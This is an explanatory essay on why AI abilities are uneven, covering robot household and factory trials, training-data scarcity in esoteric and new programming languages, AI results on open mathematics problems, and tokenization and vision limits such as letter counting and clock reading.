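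In September 2026 Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. It had practised these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. Partial success counted as failure, according to *Figure租了30套房* by the Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技. Tidying required putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person intervened even once for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, as 爱范儿 reported in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). In a demonstration video, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了* (2026). In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) sees a substantial gap between such results and dependable housework.

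Google DeepMind's newest robot model, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November, made large gains on particular movements. Compared with an earlier model, its success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (2026). A humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with 96% success. 凤凰网科技 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind did not disclose how many trials this involved or how long they took.

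All these systems learned from recordings of physical actions. An Apple team tried something quite different in the same month. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, connected Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, to a robot arm through a program called AMP1. The model looks at camera images, writes code that moves the arm, looks at the result and tries again. It had no robot demonstrations to learn from and no ready-made routines for grasping or placing. The team compared it with π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, two models trained for robots, on twelve tasks with nine trials each. Six of the tasks show the range:

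| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and banana into a bowl | 9/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| Cups nested inside the largest cup | 1/9 | 3/9 | 9/9 |
| Cubes pushed into a straight row with a spatula | 0/9 | 0/9 | 9/9 |
| Cubes covered with cups, then the yellow one uncovered | 0/9 | 0/9 | 9/9 |
| Cubes poured onto a plate | 1/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| Bowl placed on a plate | 2/9 | 0/9 | 7/9 |
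| **All twelve tasks** | **27.8%** | **45.4%** | **96.3%** |

The comparison somewhat favours AMP1, because it could restart the arm after a collision, while the same fault ended the trial for the other two. Without restarts, it still succeeded in 94 of 108 trials. In one attempt at the bowl task, the bowl was upside down on top of a bin and too wide to grip, so AMP1 slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. In another demonstration, it won a game of chess, moving the pieces itself, and then put them away in drawers.

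The task with the covered cubes is a physical test of object permanence, because the system must remember where a hidden object is. Nine trials of one task are limited evidence, but they suggest that the ability Prunty and colleagues found weakest in earlier models is no longer a general weakness.

### Evolution, scarce data or slow practice

Physical Intelligence interprets the paradox as a shortage of data, since the web is full of worked mathematics but has no instructions for moving an arm to clean a pan. The company gave an ordinary model of images and text, which had never learned from robots, the same further training as its robot model, and the ordinary model completed none of the household challenges. Figure ran a stricter comparison, which removed only the pretraining on recordings of people doing everyday activities and kept the architecture, the training method and the recordings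 of the three chores the same. Success in unfamiliar homes fell from 56% to 9%. Because the weaker model had no pretraining at all, the result doesn't show that recordings of people are better than the text and images that other robot models are first trained on.

Companies are now trying to end the shortage. Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film their chores, according to Koetsier's *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* (2026). 腾讯科技 reports that about 35 minutes of new recordings come in every second, which would add up to about 18 million hours a year. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model that learned from over 100,000 hours of real-world movements.

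A five-year-old has been awake for roughly 25,000 hours and can put toys in a basket in any home. Children learn with advantages that recordings don't provide, such as a sense of touch and the chance to choose what to try next. Even so, the comparison supports Erdil's claim that the brain learns physical skills from far less data than machines need. If so, robots are short of data because their learning methods need so much of it, which makes scarce data and evolution parts of one explanation.

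AMP1 complicates both accounts, because it did best with no robot demonstrations. Its results depended mainly on the general model behind it. On RoboLab-120, which has 120 simulated tasks, the same program succeeded 35.2% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.8% with Opus 5.5. If movement were a separate skill that needed its own long refinement, a better general-purpose model should not have helped so much. Better instructions can also make up for missing practice. Physical Intelligence's next model at first succeeded in operating an air fryer only 5% of the time, but half an hour of rewording the instructions raised this to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*.

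AMP1 is slow. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, and the model spent 211 of them working out what to do. It needed more than four minutes to nest the cups, which most people could do in a few seconds. Bagherieh and colleagues say that the method is not yet practical. Moravec argued that evolution made people very efficient at such tasks, and people are still far more efficient at them than robots. Robots are also some way from working reliably without supervision. In February 2026, a company that packs orders using Physical Intelligence's models reported rising success rates, but according to Physical Intelligence's account of the deployment, it still kept a remote team to step in. Progress is uneven across physical tasks, though, since driverless cars already carry passengers on public roads.

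Slow practice also holds robots back. AMP1's 104 successful trials took about eight hours of robot time, and a computer can test thousands of short programs in that period. Towel folding is easy to check in the everyday sense, since anyone can see whether a towel is folded, but it lacks the speed and scalability that Wei's account requires.

Simulation removes this handicap for some skills. *Introducing Helix 02* describes how Figure used only simulation to train the low-level controller that keeps its robot balanced, running more than 200,000 copies in parallel, and then transferred the controller directly to real robots. If each copy runs at normal speed, one hour gives about 23 years of practice. Balance is among the oldest skills animals have, but its age is no longer a good guide to how long engineers will need to reproduce it. Although simulation makes up for a worse way of learning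 by supplying far more experience, it doesn't explain how toddlers learn to walk in a year or so of practice.

Handling objects is harder to simulate than balance, because the program has to reproduce friction, soft materials and the many ways things slip. Practice in simulation still helps. Bagherieh and colleagues let their system keep notes and code from up to 48 practice attempts at each of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, and told it only whether each attempt had succeeded. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. They ran the practice five times for each task and tested the best run, which inflates the result, and they did not repeat the experiment on real robots.

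How well a robot can learn from this kind of practice depends on how accurately a program judges whether each attempt succeeded. AMP1, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon as its model, failed 173 of 1,200 attempts at the RoboLab-120 tasks. Bagherieh and colleagues attribute 44 of these failures to a checking program that rejected a correct result. A robot trained with that program would learn to meet its mistaken criteria.

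## How much training data exists for a task

The shortage of recorded movements partly explains why robots lag behind chatbots. A broader version of this explanation is that, across tasks of every kind, AI does well when its training data contain plenty of relevant examples and badly when the data lack them.

Whether data are plentiful depends on the number of examples, their diversity and quality, and whether they record how someone did the work or only the finished product. A model learns less about cooking from a million copies of one recipe than from a thousand different recipes, and it learns the wrong thing from wrong or garbled examples. A published novel doesn't show the drafts that the author threw away.

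Outsiders can rarely measure how much training data exists for a task, because AI companies keep most of it secret. Researchers usually estimate the amount from public sources such as GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the estimates vary with the method. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) counts 21.5 million projects in the programming language Python. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) counts 684,596, because it includes only projects labeled with the language's name.

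### Why AI became good at code

The machine-learning researcher Leandro von Werra argues in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* that AI succeeds at programming because the data is rich, by which he means volume multiplied by diversity. He disagrees with the many people who credit the clear structure of the problems. GitHub has 28 million public projects, and each year programmers save over a billion changes there and merge 500 million sets of proposed changes. These records also show how programs get fixed, so a model can learn from the broken version, the complaint about it, the argument over how to fix it and the repair.

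Science lacks such records. A paper reports the outcome of a project but usually leaves out how the scientists chose the experiment, what went wrong and what they said to each other about it. Scientists have never written down some of that know-how. Von Werra expects AI to remain weak at science until someone collects experiment logs or builds simulations that capture these steps.

Mathematics fits this account less well. Mathematicians also publish their proofs without their failed attempts, yet AI has advanced much further in mathematics than in laboratory science. Von Werra replies that developers searched the web for good mathematical text and had models generate more. The team that built Qwen2.5-Math, a Chinese model, gathered up to a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) this way. The essay also points out that computers can check mathematics, whereas checking a scientific claim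 often takes an experiment. Its explanation for the progress in mathematics therefore relies on ease of checking as well as on data.

### The same problems in rarer languages

Researchers have linked accuracy to training data by counting how often particular terms appear in it. In 2022 Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J, an open model, did sums more accurately when the numbers in them were common in its training text. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered factual questions better when more training documents mentioned the people and things involved. A computer can check all of these sums equally easily, so ease of checking doesn't explain the GPT-J result. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, which may make the sums easier.

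Programming languages allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can set the same problem in several languages and check every answer with the same tests. Sharma and Chopra gave five models 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. The models had to solve them in five esoteric languages, invented largely for amusement. Brainfuck has only eight commands. A Whitespace program contains only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play. The models received each language's documentation, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests.

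The original abstract of *EsoLang-Bench*, from March 2026, compared scores of 85–95% on standard benchmarks with 0–11% in esoteric programming languages, which it said had 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python. The two sets of scores came from different problems. A revision in May set the same 80 problems in Python, and the best models solved all of them. It also counted the projects in these languages again and found 340 to over 60,000 times fewer than in Python.

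In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra repeated the test on four of the languages with models that could edit files and run their programs any number of times.

| Language | Labelled projects on GitHub | Best model, at most five rounds of attempts | GPT-5.4 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | not tested |
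| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Without tools, no model solved anything beyond the 20 easiest problems, and showing the models three solved examples raised their scores by only 0.8 points on average. The data explanation predicts the drop from Python, but among the five rare languages, the number of projects doesn't predict the scores. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace, yet models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace.

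These languages are also hard by design, and that alone could explain the low scores. One correct Brainfuck program in the June study was 24,500 characters long. Sharma and Chopra respond that AI can solve olympiad mathematics, so difficulty alone shouldn't push scores close to zero. That shows AI can handle hard problems, but the objection is about awkward languages. Sharma and Chopra concede that a proper test would require inventing a language as complex as an existing one, then training some models on many examples of it and others on very few.

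Giagnorio and colleagues come closer to such a test with Gleam and MoonBit, two recent languages that resemble mainstream ones. In March 2024, when the training data of the newest model with a known cutoff ended, GitHub had 560 projects in Gleam and seven in MoonBit. On a set of 227 hard problems, four older models, including GPT-4o, scored 59–89% in Python and Java, 27–84% in five less common languages, and 0–1% in the two new ones. Similarity to mainstream languages evidently wasn't enough for the models to write the new ones well. However, the models had no documentation, and a good programmer who had never seen Gleam would also fail the test without it.

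The team then trained open models further on the little Gleam and MoonBit code they could find on GitHub, and the score rose to about 15%. It passed 25% when they also restored the models' ability to follow instructions, which the extra training doesn't supply. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the amount of data themselves.

The same study suggests that a language's awkward design also matters. Giagnorio and colleagues count about 970 times fewer projects in Racket than in Python, yet no model scored below 27% in Racket. Sharma and Chopra count Brainfuck as only about 340 times rarer than Python, but much stronger models scored at most 6.2% in it. If rarity were all that mattered, Brainfuck should have been easier than Racket, though the comparison is rough because the counting methods and the problems differ.

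### How tools make up for missing data

GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score rose from 6.2% without tools to 98.8% with tools in June, though it had no more training data. In March the best agent on the *EsoLang-Bench* project page had reached 13.8%. The strongest models in the June study mostly wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. They ran the generated code and corrected the Python when something went wrong. Python let them name memory cells and reuse working pieces, which is nearly impossible in Brainfuck.

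When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 correct answers out of 80 to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. This supports the data explanation, because the models had relied on turning tasks in a rare language into tasks in a common one. But GPT-5.4 still scored 36%, about six times its score without tools. Much of that gain probably came from ease of checking during use, since the model could run each program and see at once whether it worked. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) found something similar for Cangjie, a new language, where an agent that explored the documentation and tested its own code did better than models with extra training or a search tool.

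Tools didn't help every model. Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3% of the problems in the June study. Written advice to use Python to generate code barely helped the weaker models, but a small library of working Python helpers raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 correct Brainfuck answers to 64. The same library raised Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, from 4 to 7. So the amount of data in a language is a poor predictor of how well a model will do in it unless we also know what tools the model has and how well it can use them.

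### Gaps between known answers

Patchy data could make AI uneven even if all tasks were equally hard. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows this by placing tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at some points on the line. Between two known points it estimates, by drawing a straight line from one answer to the other. The true answers wander at random between the points, so the estimate gets worse further from what the AI knows. If a task lies at distance *u* from the known point on one side and *v* from the known point on the other, the expected squared error is

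σ² = uv / (u + v)

In the middle of a gap of length 2, the error is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5. In the middle of a gap of length 8, it is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2, four times as large. Two questions can look similar to a user but fall in gaps of very different lengths.

Gans also uses the model to explain why AI fails more often than an average might suggest. Imagine a bridge made of alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is

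0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Users' tasks are more likely to fall in long gaps between the points a model knows than in short ones. If those points lie at random with density λ, the average error over all tasks is 1/(3λ), twice the average error in a gap of average length.

Doubling the amount of knowledge halves this error. The spans of the bridge shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. More data therefore improve the AI everywhere without changing the relative unevenness. The fall in the jaggedness index *J* between the two Gemini models is consistent with this, because *J* measures absolute differences, which would also shrink in Gans's model.

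The model gives a reason for surprising failures but can't predict which tasks will fail, because Gans assumes that the gaps occur at random. Predicting them would require separately measuring how densely the training data cover each kind of task. In its basic form, the model also allows AI only to interpolate between answers it already has, so unsolved problems are a good test of the model.

### Problems with no answer in the data

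Nobody has written down the solution to an open problem in mathematics, so a model can't have learned it in training. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a single year.

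These results refute the strongest form of the data explanation. Von Werra, writing well before them, saw "no notable signs of generalization" in language models and thought they tend to fail on new tasks. A weaker form survives, in which the training data need only contain the ingredients of a solution. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, and mathematicians gave their first impressions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One of them, Roman Sauer, recognised a trick from his own papers in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics.

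OpenAI's model also proved that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. In both cases, the training data contained techniques but not the combination that solved the problem.

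Perhaps most human mathematicians also only combine old techniques. But if any new combination of old techniques counts as staying within the training data, the explanation rules out very little. Its proponents would have to specify in advance how far apart the techniques may be.

The count also favours problems with plenty of data, because a problem that many papers mention comes with partial results, failed approaches and links to other fields. djbinder's ranking therefore can't show how AI does on obscure problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it produced results on 372 (9%), solving 63% of those in full and another 27% in special cases. Lean can check a proof of any of these problems in much the same way, so ease of checking doesn't explain which ones the model solved. Comparing how much mathematicians had written about the solved and unsolved problems would test whether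 the amount of data does.

AI also did not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which are often easy to check once found. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's results. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### Data that models make for themselves

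OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems. Proofs like these can become training data for the next model, which is how easy checking can make scarce data plentiful. A model attempts a problem many times, a checking program discards the failures, and developers train the model on the rest. The improved model then succeeds more often and produces more examples.

The quality of the new data depends on the check. Suppose that a model's attempts are right with probability *p*, and that the check accepts every right answer but also lets through a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

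p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the model is right 5% of the time and the check lets through 5% of wrong answers, only 51% of the new examples are right. If the check lets through 0.1%, the share rises to 98%. Without any check it stays at 5%.

A method called MultiPL-T does this for rare programming languages. *Agnostics* (2025) describes how it translates tests from Python, has a model write several candidate programs in the rare language, and trains only on those that pass. Without this filter, models tend to write poor programs in these languages, and models trained on those programs are poor too.

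Like reinforcement learning, the method needs a few successes to start with. The five models Sharma and Chopra tested made eight attempts at each of the 80 Whitespace problems, and none of the 3,200 programs passed, which would have left a filter with nothing to keep. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems once it could use tools, so a developer could now produce Whitespace training data.

Models can also generate useful data without a check. Von Werra asked Claude for four stories about historic events, and three were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Giving the model a different Wikipedia article each time makes the stories more varied and keeps their facts accurate. This method restates existing knowledge in new forms, but it can't establish whether a new proof or program is right.

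Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, put data and checking into one economic model. Its simplest version has two equations for each task *i*:

Dᵢ(t) = Dᵢ(0) + total output of task i up to time t

AI productivity at task i = fᵢ × Dᵢ^η, with η between 0 and 1

Here *D* is the stock of data and *η* sets how quickly extra data lose their value. If *η* is 0.5, a company needs four times the data to double productivity. Businesses use AI for a task once AI costs less than human labour, and the AI's work then adds to the stock of data.

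Farboodi and colleagues suggest that the factor *f*, which differs between tasks, could stand for how fast a task yields data, and that easier-to-verify tasks may yield data faster. With *η* at 0.5, a task with twice the *f* needs a quarter of the data to reach the same productivity. On this reading, existing records set the starting stock of data, and ease of checking affects how quickly that stock raises productivity. This matches the earlier sketch of how long mastery takes, in which data raise the starting level *a* and checking raises the rate *r*.

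The match is loose, because the data in this model are a by-product of ordinary work, like the recordings driverless cars make as they carry passengers, whereas an AI that practises against a checker can produce data for tasks nobody performs commercially. Companies also buy data for tasks AI can't yet do, which Farboodi and colleagues regard as a temporary need. Their results are derived from assumptions, and they don't estimate *f* for real tasks, so the link between checking and data remains a plausible assumption in their work.

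In their fuller version, data from one task can improve AI at another. That could explain how AMP1 controlled a robot arm with no robot demonstrations, if what Claude had learned from code and images carried over to movement. This transfer also makes the data explanation harder to refute, because unless researchers measure it in advance, they can credit any success at a data-poor task to data from some other task.

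## Failures that come from how models read and see

Models get some easy questions wrong because of how their input is prepared. Software converts text and pictures into numbers before they reach the model, and details that people notice at once, such as the letters in a word, can be hard to recover from those numbers. If this explanation is right, AI should do badly at tasks that depend on details the conversion hides, even if the tasks are easy for people to do or for a computer to check.

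### How text becomes tokens

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. For the word "strawberry", the conversion works as follows:

1. Before training, developers build the list from a sample of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. The method then repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often and adds the result to the list.
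2. A program called a tokenizer splits the word into pieces on the list, perhaps *str*, *aw* and *berry*.
3. The tokenizer replaces each piece with its number on the list.
4. The model looks up each number in a table and gets a row of values, which training has adjusted.

Developers choose the list of tokens a model uses, so different models can split the same word differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model and nine in another.

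The list number for *berry* gives no sign that the piece contains two r's, so the model has to learn this from its training text. That is possible in principle. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, a model that has learned how many r's each token contains only needs to add them up:

r's in "strawberry" = 1 (*str*) + 0 (*aw*) + 2 (*berry*) = 3

To reverse a word, the model must also know the order of the letters inside each token. Reversing only the order of the tokens in "strawberry" would give "berryawstr". Tokenization can also make long sums harder. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 24427 into 244 and 27, and 7120 into 712 and 0. The last token then covers two digits of one number and one digit of the other, so the columns don't line up. Some tokenizers avoid this by giving every digit its own token.

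### Working with letters and working with words

If tokens cause the trouble, a model should be able to do with whole words what it can't do with letters. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *One Byte, One Token* (2026) using CUTE, a benchmark of small edits to text. The word and letter edits are equally easy to check, but the model Qwen3.8-27B, answering without writing out any reasoning first, was right 98.0% of the time when inserting words into a sentence and only 21.2% when inserting letters into a word. For deletions, the figures were 96.8% and 67.5%.

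Older models show a similar effect for locating letters, though hardly any for counting them. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, the best of them GPT-4o, on counting and locating letters in words. Counting a given letter was the easiest task, with 77.3% accuracy on average, and accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the number of tokens in the word. Finding a letter's last position was the hardest, at 32.4%. The length of the token containing the letter predicted GPT-4o's errors in finding a letter's first position better than any other feature measured. The correlation was modest, at −0.25, but longer tokens do seem to make letters harder to locate.

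A stronger test is to change the input. Some developers build models that read single bytes, so that every English letter is separate. Three teams compared such models with token-based ones on CUTE:

| Comparison | With tokens | With bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 80.8% | 99.9% |
| Olmo 3, before and after conversion to bytes | 56.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before and after conversion to bytes | 75.2% | 84.0% |
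| The same two Qwen versions, reasoning in writing first | 89.4% | 91.2% |

The first row comes from *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Even the smallest byte model, with 200 million parameters, scored 99.2%, far above a token model fifteen times its size. The byte models also had two training aids that the token models lacked, so reading bytes instead of tokens may not account for the whole gap.

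The Olmo result shows that seeing letters makes spelling easier to learn, but that much still depends on training. *Bolmo* (2025) converted Olmo 3, an open model, and included some letter exercises that made up about 0.04% of the training data. When the original model received the same further training but kept its tokens, its score rose to 72.9%, an increase of about three-quarters of the full gain. Without such exercises, the byte models did not pick up this knowledge in their short training.

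Bytes have drawbacks that help explain why companies keep using tokens. A text is about four times as long in bytes as in tokens, and Wang and colleagues found that token models predict text better for the same amount of computation. The converted Qwen model produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original's speed. It also lost some knowledge that the original had attached to whole characters. Its accuracy at picking out characters that sound alike fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) found no clear winner between bytes and tokens on standard benchmarks.

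### Spelling it out and writing code

The last row of the table shows an easier remedy, spelling the word out. When a model writes "s, t, r, a, w" and so on, each letter becomes its own token, and the model can work on the letters one by one. Spelling raised the original Qwen model's score by 14 points, more than the conversion to bytes did. It can be slow, because some of these simple edits took thousands of tokens.

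Writing code works even better for letters. To count the r's in a word, a model only has to copy the word into a one-line program, which has access to the letters, so the model doesn't need to know the spelling. Any current model that can run code can therefore avoid most of these errors if it recognises when to use code.

### Why likely answers come out right more often

Token boundaries don't explain every counting error. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted the items in lists of random strings 7 to 24 percentage points more accurately than those in the comparison lists, possibly because the strings were easier to tell apart, although they took about four times as many tokens. In another test, 85% of one model's answers for a list of 11 items were "12". The model seems to have been biased towards certain numbers whatever the list contained.

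*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had predicted errors of this kind from the way language models learn. Autoregression means producing text one token at a time, each based on the text so far. Because pretraining favours text that people are likely to write, the paper predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer and likelihood should be irrelevant. It also predicted that the wording of the question would have a similar but weaker effect, and that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same complexity.

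A shift cipher is a good test. It moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw". Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a very odd one. A simplified calculation shows how an odd message can still go wrong. Suppose that a model's partial decoding favours the correct message over a more ordinary one by 10 to 1, but the ordinary one is 50 times as common in text. The odds in favour of the correct message are then

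10 × 1/50 = 1/5

so the wrong message is five times as likely to come out. If the model decodes more carefully and the evidence rises to 1,000 to 1, the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of the correct message.

Reasoning in writing should therefore weaken the effect without removing it, and results from OpenAI's o1 fit that prediction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), o1 decoded 92% of the most probable shift-cipher messages but only 47% of the least probable. It often did better than earlier models, most clearly at swapping certain words in a sentence with the words before them. It also wrote more tokens when the answer was improbable, so part of the effect now appeared as longer reasoning instead of errors. Those figures are two years old, and today's models can decode a shift cipher with a short program.

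### Clocks

In a common design for models that accept images, an image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns the colours in each patch into a row of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the tokens of the question. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture 768 pixels square becomes 48 × 48 = 2,304 patches. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes a benchmark called BlindTest, which includes the task of judging whether two circles overlap, touch or leave a narrow gap. A gap of two pixels is an eighth of the width of such a patch, and the model can detect it only if the encoder's numbers preserve it.

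Reading analogue clocks is the best-known difficulty of this kind. ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025, uses 180 clock designs. The best model at launch read 13.3% of them correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* that GPT-5.6 Sol was at 66.7% by September. When models were wrong in the March results, their median error was one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

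Models are biased towards some clock times, much as they are biased towards likely messages. Advertisements usually show watches at 10:10, and *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tended to give that answer whatever the clock showed. Image generators have the same bias. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 20 current generators for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of the pictures. The share rose to 75% when Cazzaniga also supplied a drawing of a dial with the hands in place.

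Newer models still seem to struggle with unusual times. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) tested a new way of generating clock pictures and used three AI systems to read the results. A reading counted as correct if both hands were within six degrees of the requested time.

| Reader | Quarter-hour times | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained only to read clocks | 77.7% | 77.6% |
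| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |

The specialised network read both sets of pictures equally accurately, so the general models' drop in accuracy probably comes from how they read the pictures. They may favour common times or be less accurate when a hand points between the numerals. A small network can learn to read these pictures more reliably than two leading models.

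### Depth and movement

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested whether models judge a scene in three dimensions or by how it looks in the flat picture. In one scene, a cube has to pass through a gap between two objects. The cube is close to the viewer and covers 132 pixels, while the gap is further away and covers only 60. But on the ground the gap is 1.85 units wide and the cube 1.12, so the cube fits. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it did not. When given an overhead map of the same scene, all three answered correctly.

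In half of Dan's questions the flat picture suggests the right answer, and in the other half it misleads. On the medium-difficulty questions, GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% of the first kind correctly and 61.0% of the second. The three models scored 76% to 86% overall from pictures at a low reasoning setting, but 99% to 100% when they received coordinates and a definition of each relation. They could evidently reason about the layout when it was given to them, but failed to recover it from the picture. More reasoning narrowed but did not close the gap for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 on questions about fitting through openings.

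Sometimes the encoder passes on the information needed for a visual task, but the language model uses it poorly. In two small open models, Dan could recover the objects' positions on the ground from the language model's internal values about as well as from exact pixel measurements. Yet when the same models drew the scene from above, they kept only 25% and 31% of its true depth relative to its width.

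Models also have trouble with moving images. *Lost in Motion* (2026) tested four models from Google and OpenAI on reading a gauge. All four could read it correctly at the start, but most lost track of the needle as it moved. In one case, a model's readings stayed almost constant while the needle turned.

Models are not bad at every spatial task, though. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model has to produce a floor plan of a flat from about 20 photographs. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human score.

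Tools help models less with pictures than with letters. A program can measure pixels exactly, but the model first has to work out which pixels belong to, say, the minute hand of a clock. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models code and tools for inspecting images, then asked them 161 questions about scientific pictures, three times each. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64% correctly all three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher, 60% to 59%.

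### What a network learns when it needs only part of a skill

If a model can receive details and still not use them, its training may matter as much as its input. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied this in an artificial game simple enough that every correct answer can be calculated. Each board has five slots, and four records each add a weight to one of them. The lower task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper task is to predict the type of the next board, which depends only on the total in slot 1 and on earlier boards.

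Tsiokos trained small networks on the upper task alone, then used a probe, a simple program that estimates the totals from a network's internal values. The probe recovered the slot 1 total on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. The networks had learned to add well only where the upper task needed it. When Tsiokos changed the task so that all five totals counted, the probe recovered all five on 88–95% of boards.

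The networks made very small errors on average but still failed on particular boards. In one set of three networks, most of the boards each network misread had slot 1 totals close to the cutoffs between types (57 of 58, 289 of 328 and 87 of 87).

The form of the input also affected the errors. Tsiokos gave some networks the exact totals, either with a separate input for every possible total or as fractions. The three networks with separate inputs misread 0, 0 and 2 of 24,435 boards, while the three given fractions misread 317, 121 and 10, although both groups had the same information. Networks could also lose a skill. Three added perfectly at first, but after a single round of adjustment for the upper task they were right on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 short sequences.

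This suggests why a language model's spelling might be patchy. Predicting the next word often requires knowing what "strawberry" means but rarely requires knowing its sixth letter. However, the networks had only about 40,000 parameters, Tsiokos trained only three per condition, and all the tasks came from one family of games. The fall in the other slots also depends on the probe. A more flexible probe still recovered their totals on about 38% of boards, down from about 60%, so the networks had not lost them entirely. And even when a probe can read a total, that doesn't prove the network uses it. Some failures remained unexplained, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

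### Easy to check, yet slow to improve

A computer can generate and mark unlimited numbers of letter puzzles, ciphers and clock drawings. If ease of checking alone determined what AI does well, these should have been among the first tasks it mastered. Wei could again reply that developers had little reason to train for them. Two results support that reply. Letter exercises that made up a tiny share of the training data were associated with a gain of 16 points on CUTE. ClockBench scores rose fivefold in a year, which Illingworth attributes to the existence of a benchmark and unlimited labelled examples.

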